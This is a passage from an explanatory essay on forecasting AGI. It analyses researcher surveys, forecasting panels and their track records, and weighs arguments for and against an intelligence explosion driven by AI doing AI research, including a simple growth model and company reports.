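How Anna came to hear the opinion also matters. Suppose there are a hundred well-known veterans and a journalist wants to interview one who thinks AGI is near. On Anna's figures, the journalist has about thirty to choose from if AGI is near and fifteen if it is far off. The interview will appear in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Anna should not change her estimate. The same is true if the journalist looks for a sceptic. She would learn more from a veteran picked at random, particularly one who could tell her something not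 already public, such as how often the robot hands in his laboratory drop unfamiliar objects.

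## What surveys and forecasting panels predict, and how well they have done

Surveys select researchers by a rule and ask them all the same questions, so the results don't depend on whom a journalist chose to quote. In the best-known series, the year by which the combined forecast gives human-level machines a 50% chance of existing has moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight years. That year depends heavily on how the surveyors worded the question and combined the answers.

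### The main surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 549 people, of whom 170 replied. Those invited included participants in several conferences, members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. More than 40% of the replies came from people at conferences on AGI, who presumably chose the subject because they found it promising. Among the 29 most-cited authors who replied, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050.

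Katja Grace's group AI Impacts has since surveyed researchers four times, asking people who had recently published at leading AI conferences about HLMI. The first three rows of the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The last comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the newest survey.

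| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed over six years, then moved thirteen years closer between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

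AI Impacts collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024, three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2042 forecast therefore predates the recent mathematical proofs and most of the gains on coding tasks.

A newer but much smaller poll suggests that opinion has changed a lot since. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% thought that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. In total, 66% thought that AGI already existed or would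 arrive within five years, though the poll's definition left out physical work and cost.

In the same poll, 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% and 52% add up to 118%, at least 18% gave both answers. Some may have contradicted themselves by saying that AGI exists and still needs a breakthrough, but the rest evidently expect the breakthrough soon.

### Every task or every occupation

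In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. Occupations are made of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 56 in 2024.

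AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so respondents didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but no single forecaster could consistently hold both views. Sarma and colleagues, who also discuss the gap, describe HLMI as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. That is Müller and Bostrom's definition, and it would make a gap of several decades easy to understand. AI Impacts used a stricter definition, which makes the gap much harder to explain.

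In a preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that difference seems too small to explain a gap of 69 years unless respondents thought a major disruption very likely. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

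The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought machines would take over last. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's work will probably notice obstacles that they would overlook in the phrase "every task". The jobs people named were not always physical. Computer and mathematical occupations were the most common answer, with 91 responses, ahead of healthcare practitioners and technicians with 56. That looks odd in 2026, since AI has advanced most in software and mathematics.

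A sceptic can therefore accurately quote 2116 and an enthusiast 2047 from the same survey, but neither can claim that researchers clearly agree with him.

A smaller change of wording doubled the expected wait for HLMI. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents in which years the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the others how likely HLMI was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first wording gave a 50% chance after 17 years and the second after 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they weighted both equally and got 24 years, or 2047. The difference between the two results is larger than the thirteen-year shift between surveys, but the shift is still informative because AI Impacts used both wordings in each survey.

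The 2023 survey also repeated the question about fractional progress from the previous section. At a constant pace of progress, the answers implied a median of 19 years to reach human level in the respondents' own areas. This is much closer to the HLMI date than to the date for occupations.

### How thousands of answers become one date

Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers, which gives a curve that starts at zero and rises towards 100%. One number sets the curve's shape and another stretches it over time. AI Impacts then averages the curves year by year and publishes the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

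Curve fitting matters most when the date lies far beyond the years in the question. Suppose one respondent gives full automation a 2% chance within 10 years, 4% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve through these points reaches 50% after more than 300 years. A second respondent says 0.5%, 2% and 10%, and her curve reaches 50% after about 160 years, because her probabilities rise faster. Neither respondent gave a date for 50%. For respondents who answered about fixed periods, any date more than fifty years away is an extrapolation, so the dates for all occupations are less reliable than those for HLMI. The curve also has to approach 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that full automation may never happen.

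Averaging can hide disagreement. If five researchers put the probability of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 85%, 50%, 15% and 5%, the average is 50%, and 2047 becomes the group's date even though only one of them gave that probability. The real answers also varied widely, but only 10% of the 671 respondents AI Impacts asked said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about HLMI.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original report on the 2016 survey, gives 100 years as the median of the individual answers for a 50% chance of full automation, which means 2116. The averaged curves from the same survey give 2136.

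### Who answers

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations for the 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or about 10%. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. With such a low response rate, the answers alone prove little about the people who didn't reply. If half of the respondents expect HLMI before some date, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anything from 5% to 95%, depending on what the other 90% think.

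Those extremes are worth taking seriously only if there is reason to think that opinions about HLMI strongly affect who replies. AI Impacts looked for such bias in 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but AI Impacts could compare only characteristics it could observe in people who did not reply, and these did not include their views on HLMI. Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is, and she accepts that the group's terse description of the 2022 survey may be part of the reason.

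The choice of whom to invite may matter more. In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a different mix of countries would have produced a different date. Seniority seems to matter less. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found that seniority did not predict respondents' HLMI dates in the 2016 survey. Veterans and newcomers in that survey differed in their estimates of past progress.

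AI Impacts finds its survey respondents through conferences where the leading AI companies now publish less, so those companies' staff are probably underrepresented. They know the most about unreleased systems, but they have a financial interest in optimism. Including more of them would probably make the predicted date earlier, but it might not make the forecast more accurate.

### Panels and forecasting groups

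The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which questions the same people repeatedly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Its definition of AGI is demanding, since AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

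Those dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. A forecaster who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) rather than 50%. This only approximates the panel's view, because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. Reporting that "experts expect AGI in 2050" would overstate the panel's confidence.

An earlier result from the panel is harder to interpret. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. They gave 28% to a scenario in which AI remains a useful assistant. A reader objected that this misreports the experts' answers. The objection is somewhat plausible, since people who gave such a system a 23% chance by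 2030 would be unlikely to give AGI only about 40% by 2050. But the rapid scenario isn't the same as AGI, and the experts answered the questions at different times.

Sarma and colleagues report that the panel's median expert also thought AI's effect on society by 2040 would be comparable to that of a "technology of the century". That sounds more like electricity than the whole industrial revolution, so it probably falls short of transformative AI.

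In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, one system must pass several tests, including a conversation test, school mathematics and an old video game. The definition of the "first general AI system" adds harder examinations and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Neither definition requires AI to outperform people in every occupation, so a system could meet both and still be far from HLMI.

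The AI Futures Project gives the earliest date, but for a different event, the intelligence explosion. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in November 2026 that it now looks as though this will happen in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Like the group's earlier forecasts, this one depends on when AI can take over AI research.

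Different definitions explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 and then improves as fast as Kokotajlo expects, it will outperform professionals at desk work long before 2050. The LEAP experts must expect either that AI will take over AI research much later or that it will improve much more slowly afterward.

### How the forecasts have turned out

By most accounts, no forecast of AGI has come true yet, but AI Impacts also asks about smaller milestones. It counts a milestone as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year of deciding to try.

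Researchers' forecasts for language and code were much too late. In the summer of 2022, they expected AI to write simple Python programs from a description in around 2027. ChatGPT, released that November, could often do this, and its successors soon did it routinely. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but language models were doing so by 2023.

The largest error was in mathematics. In October 2023 respondents expected to wait 22 years for AI to prove theorems good enough for top journals, and 27 years for it to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, and according to the Lean community blog, several separately written programs checked its steps. A strict judge might not count it, because a mathematician steered the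 work. If it does count, it came after only three years, which the forecasters had thought very unlikely. For example, a constant yearly chance that adds up to 50% after 27 years gives only 7% in the first three.

Survey respondents were too optimistic about robots. In 2016 they expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker within about six years. In the 2023 survey, after that time had passed, respondents still placed the milestone in the future. Grace and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey had later predicted dates in 2023 than in 2016, so respondents did not become more optimistic about everything as AI improved. In 2023 they expected a robot that could wire a new house to be 17 years away, and nothing since has made that estimate look far too cautious.

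A list of milestones that AI reached early is misleading by itself, because forecasts that were too optimistic take longer to fail. If a researcher said in 2023 that a task would take 12 years, she could already have been shown to be too cautious, but she can't be shown to be too optimistic until after 2035. A fair test adds up the probabilities that forecasters gave for success by the end of 2026 on all 39 tasks in the survey, and compares the total with the number achieved by then. For example, if they gave ten tasks a 20% chance each, two successes would be about right and seven would suggest that they had seriously underestimated AI progress.

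Benchmark forecasts partly avoid this problem, because they concern a score on a fixed date. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. They expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

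LEAP's newest forecasts may repeat the error. In the spring of 2026 its members predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, experts gave a forecast of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months between late April and December. At the pace reported in November, one doubling every 3.6 months, the length would reach about 7.5 hours by December. The same report put recent models' horizon at about a working week. If that figure is for 50% success, as METR's usually are, the experts can be right only if the horizon at 80% success is about a twelfth as long.

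Superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts this time. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

### From milestones to AGI

The track record supports earlier dates for automated AI research much more strongly than for HLMI. The software forecasts were too late, evidently because forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks that a computer can run and check. Automated AI research depends largely on such tasks. HLMI also depends on robots, and the same forecasters overestimated how fast robots would improve.

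Even perfect forecasts of benchmark scores would not settle when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median for AGI was around 2031 when he discussed the question, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. They could agree on every benchmark result for the next two years and still disagree about how those results would affect research and the economy.

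Accurate forecasts about 2025 are therefore weak evidence that someone is right about 2035. Forecasting errors are more useful if they reveal a specific mistake. For example, a forecaster who repeatedly underestimates how quickly AI will become able to do software tasks should correct that part of her model and check how much her AGI date depended on it.

### Ways of combining opinions

AI Impacts gives every respondent the same weight. Giving more weight to people with good track records was more accurate than a simple average in tournaments on world politics that American intelligence agencies funded between 2011 and 2015. Those forecasters answered hundreds of questions, most of which were resolved within a year. There are far fewer results by which to judge AI forecasters.

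If one forecaster is right 70% of the time and another 60%, there is a 40% chance that the worse forecaster will score at least as well as the better one on ten independent yes-or-no questions. Ten benchmark questions from the same year are not independent, since one surprisingly good model can settle all of them. Weighting forecasters by their record on geopolitical questions would favour superforecasters, while weighting them by their record on the 2022 questions about mathematics would favour AI experts.

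Shared information causes a different problem. If any two respondents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* answers is only as accurate as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.1, which is an invented but modest figure. Then the 738 answers from 2022 are worth about 9.9 independent answers, and the 2,778 from 2023 are worth about 10. Almost four times as many people add practically nothing, because they read the same papers and use the same systems. A larger sample does measure researchers' average opinion more precisely. As Grace and colleagues point out, that is why the confidence interval around their curve narrowed in 2023, and not because respondents had come to agree.

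When forecasters have different information, their average can be too close to 50%. Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 50%, and each then finds separate evidence that is four times as likely if AGI is near. Each moves to 80%, so their average is also 80%. But someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the ratios and get odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If Anna and Ben had found the same evidence, 80% would be right. Forecasting teams often correct for this by moving the average further from 50%, which also worked well in the intelligence tournaments.

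Applying that correction to the alarming AI forecasts of November 2026 would probably be a mistake. Mother Jones describes the forecasters as a small world, in which two of the three it quotes, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. The most influential new evidence was a single, heavily redacted METR report on Anthropic. Three forecasts that draw on one report deserve more weight than one forecast, but far less than three times as much.

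Differing definitions also limit the value of averaging forecasts. The AI Futures Project's 2027 is a date for AI taking over AI research, while the LEAP experts' 2050 is a date for AI outperforming people in every desk job, so the midpoint, around 2038, is not a forecast of anything.

Evidence on which forecasting method works over decades is scarce. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues scored forecasts about world politics made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Expertise can therefore help with long-range forecasts, though not reliably, and neither question resembles the arrival of a new technology. Without a better test, giving equal weight to each answer to the same question is a sensible default, mainly because ten or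 twenty benchmark results are too few to justify more elaborate weights.

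## How the record is used in the debate about the singularity

Surveys mostly cover when machines will match people, while the debate about the singularity is about whether AI systems that improve AI systems would then make progress keep accelerating. Both sides appeal to the history of the field. Sceptics point out that progress has needed more and more effort, and their opponents reply that people did nearly all of that work.

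### The argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. That conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. They imply that the machine could design a better one, but they don't establish how much better it would be or how long the work would take.

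The philosopher David Chalmers filled in some of the missing steps in *The Singularity* (2010):

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Therefore, there will be superintelligence before too long, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it.

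Chalmers allows centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon". He supports the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should manage it faster. For the second, he argues that people can usually improve a program or learning algorithm once they have it.

Chalmers's third premise depends on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers mentions this possibility, and notes that the thesis has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

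He offers little evidence for the thesis. He observes that a fairly small advantage in ability over an average person let Alan Turing invent a computer, while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so greater intelligence need not bring greater design ability.

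### Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates

The argument contains no date, but several of its supporters added one. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He gave a range of 2005 to 2030, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

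The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive by about 2030 and the singularity around 2045. He extrapolated the growth of computing power and estimated when people would be able to emulate a whole human brain. Chalmers thought most neuroscientists would find that estimate too optimistic. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

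Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of a singularity by 2021, which he later withdrew, also relied on hardware trends. He imagined that computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work. If AI systems did that work, each doubling would make them think twice as fast, so the first would take two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take four years in total.

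By most accounts, Yudkowsky's date and Vinge's thirty years have passed without superhuman machines, as Good's "by the end of the century" did earlier. Vinge's outer limit of 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045 are still in the future. The missed dates are evidence against forecasting AI from hardware alone, and Chalmers had already argued that software was the main obstacle. They are not evidence about the speed of an intelligence explosion, because predictions of that speed apply only once an explosion has started.

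### Why sceptics expect progress to slow

Thorstad makes better use of the record by arguing that research gets harder as it proceeds. He compares it to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip-makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the research effort that went into each doubling rose about eighteen-fold.

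Thorstad also warns against extrapolating a rapid rise. A famous 1960 model of world population, fitted to growth at the time, predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed. Nick Bostrom's 2014 model of an intelligence explosion has the same mathematical form. In it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims like this need far stronger evidence than anyone has offered. That is a fair demand of Bostrom's model, but it has less force against Chalmers, whose argument allows decades and does not require intelligence to become infinite.

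The computer scientist Toby Walsh gives diminishing returns as one of six objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argues that a machine could improve itself forever and still never become twice as intelligent, if each improvement were half the size of the last. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as they do in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... Yampolskiy is right that diminishing returns need not impose a ceiling, but this series needs more than 272 million terms to pass 20, so it also illustrates progress without an explosion.

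Thorstad cites bottlenecks as another reason to doubt an explosion. If AI cuts the time for nine-tenths of a process to zero, the remaining tenth still takes as long as before, so the whole process becomes only ten times faster. But a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of AI research into one, which would greatly affect when transformative AI arrives.

Thorstad and Walsh also mention physical limits, and Walsh adds that some mathematical problems are unsolvable for any computer. Yampolskiy answers that the limits may be far above human intelligence and that a superintelligence needn't solve unsolvable problems. Walsh agrees that machines probably have higher limits than brains, so this objection is weak unless someone shows that the limits are close to human intelligence.

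Another dispute is about measurement. Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear growth in performance, for example in chess ratings. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. However, every 400 points of chess rating multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published a year later, is a candidate, though Naam's criticism of its tidy tasks applies here too.

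Walsh points out that growth which looks exponential on one scale is a straight line on another. An intelligence explosion depends on how much a better system speeds up the next round of research, and this effect can be measured without defining a unit of intelligence.

### When AI does the research

Walsh thought one of his strongest objections was that doing a task well is different from getting better at learning. In 2016 he wrote that deep learning had improved speech recognition but had not improved deep learning, because people still designed every new algorithm. Yampolskiy considered this probably the strongest of the six. The objection holds up poorly now because AI systems write much of the code for their successors and test some of the ideas.

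The main reply to the sceptics is that a record made by human researchers is a poor guide to progress once machines do the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. Training a new human researcher takes more than twenty years, while an AI researcher can be copied as quickly as a file if there are chips to run it on.

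Thorstad answers that returns decline because the problems get harder, whoever works on them. He is right about that, but the argument he is answering requires the number of researchers, or their speed, to grow faster than the difficulty. It doesn't require AI to find the problems easier. In the past the number of researchers grew slowly because it depended on people.

### A simple growth model

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips and its AI systems do all of its research. When the laboratory doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But the next doubling in efficiency takes more work.

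Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, during a period of steady progress. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. There are twice as many researchers to do it, so the time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2

If *r* is 2, the work needed for each doubling grows by a factor of 1.41 while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If *r* is 0.5, the work grows fourfold, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

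The table compares three hypothetical fields in which efficiency doubles every year while people do the research. AI then takes over all of the research, at a level where the first doubling also takes a year.

| *r* | Yearly growth in human effort before the handover | First three doublings after it | Ten doublings, about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | 3.3 years |
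| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24 and 48 months | 1,023 years |

All three fields have the same history of progress. Someone who knew only that efficiency had doubled every year could not tell whether the next thousandfold improvement would take three years or a thousand. She would also need to know how fast research effort had grown.

Chips show why ideas becoming harder to find doesn't by itself rule out acceleration. From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of transistor count (*r* ≈ 5). Thorstad cites chips as a prime example of declining research productivity, and productivity did decline. But progress would have sped up dramatically if transistors had been able to do chip research in proportion to their number. Since they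 couldn't, the history of chips isn't evidence about whether AI can do research in this way.

The model leaves out the experiments that research needs, and the supply of computation for them doesn't automatically double when the number of researchers does. If doubling the AI workforce raises total research effort by only 41%, *r* has to exceed 2 before progress accelerates. The model also leaves out that the return can fall over time, so a period of acceleration can end. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be fast without self-amplification.

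Where *r* is above 1, the model reaches infinity in a finite time, which is surely wrong. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such growth requires the time between generations of AI to shrink rapidly towards zero. In Yudkowsky's series, the eleventh doubling takes 17 hours and the twenty-first takes one minute. Developers currently need weeks or months just to train a large model. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, so rejecting the literal singularity does not rule out a very fast takeoff.

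### What the companies report

Most of the evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that Claude writes 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent. The amount of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This doesn't mean that research is eight times faster, because a laboratory can write much more code without learning much more.

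A comparison of research decisions is more relevant. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computation used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026) puts the median researcher's use of agents at roughly $600 a day by late August, up from almost nothing in February. OpenAI's figures measure its spending on agents, which is evidence that its researchers find them useful but not of how much faster the researchers make discoveries.

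METR's study of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives a less impressive picture of AI agents. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work. The Decoder reports that AI agents starting from an already highly optimised version made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. If agents inside the companies are also making only the easy improvements, some of the recent gains will not continue.

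### Whether the feedback is strong enough

The most careful attempt to combine this evidence is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if developers stopped adding people and chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI ability > 1

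The return to research is *r* in the simple model. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so *r* equals 1. They measure ability on Epoch AI's index, where doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To complete the loop, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, so each point must increase research effort by about 15%.

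Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently added about 9% to engineers' productivity. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and by April 2026 Anthropic's staff said it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

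That conclusion is reasonable but fragile. The fourfold figure is self-reported and very likely too high, and people's work is only part of what research needs, so the true effect may be well below 9%. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of them added 19%, which is above the threshold. If the real gain was only twofold and also came from those eight points, each added 9%.

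The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With effort still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the current 9%. With the sixfold improvement estimated from benchmark scores, the threshold would be just over 9%. But it would be higher if effort has been growing much faster than threefold, as OpenAI's hundredfold figure might suggest. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the researchers called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

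METR later found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic was also increasing its spending on computation about fourfold a year, so the finding doesn't establish whether any of this acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that it would remain without such growth in spending.

Even a real acceleration could be confined to tasks whose results a program can check, such as making code run faster. It could also stop early. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve slow it down.

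### What famous names add

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. Their involvement is good evidence that serious people inside and outside the companies think it could happen. It is much weaker evidence about whether the return to research is above or below the threshold, since nobody can determine that from long experience in the field.

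Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how laboratories divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Pachocki and Clark could supply figures that outsiders can't, because their employers hold the data. Publishing those figures would do more to settle the dispute than another signature. Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's report on AI-written code, so his signature is not independent of that report.

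In May 2026, Clark forecast a 60% chance that an AI system could build its successor on its own by the end of 2028. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computation, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. These forecasts are compatible, because a system could build its successor without doing it much faster than people do.

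Headlines overstate the agreement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that leading figures in AI believe the singularity has arrived, and defines it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. This definition is much weaker than what Good and Chalmers meant, because it covers any case where AI usefully helps to improve AI, even if the effect soon fades.

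### The date of AGI and the speed of what follows

Walsh and Chalmers disagree about the singularity but not very much about dates. Walsh, who was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, expected in 2016 that superhuman AI would arrive in thirty or forty years, and he thought people might have to program much of it "painfully" themselves. Chalmers, who defended the idea of an explosion, would have been surprised in 2010 to see human-level AI within thirty years, and he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half. Walsh's forecast was the earlier of the two, even though it was for superhuman AI and Chalmers's was for human-level AI.

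Seventy years of research without AGI are evidence about when it will arrive, but little evidence about how fast AI will improve afterwards. That speed depends on the returns to research done by AI, which nobody could observe while people did all the work. A sceptic of the singularity can consistently hold that AGI is close and that progress beyond it will be slow, because new chips, data centres and experiments will still take time.

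But the speed of AI-led research can change when AGI arrives, because the feedback can begin before then. Chalmers noted that a system well below human level overall could start the process if it were good enough at improving AI. Suppose AGI is twenty years away at the current pace of research. If AI doubles that pace from now on, AGI is ten years away, even if the pace never rises again. So a sceptic can be right that there will be no explosion and still be wrong by a decade about when AGI will arrive.
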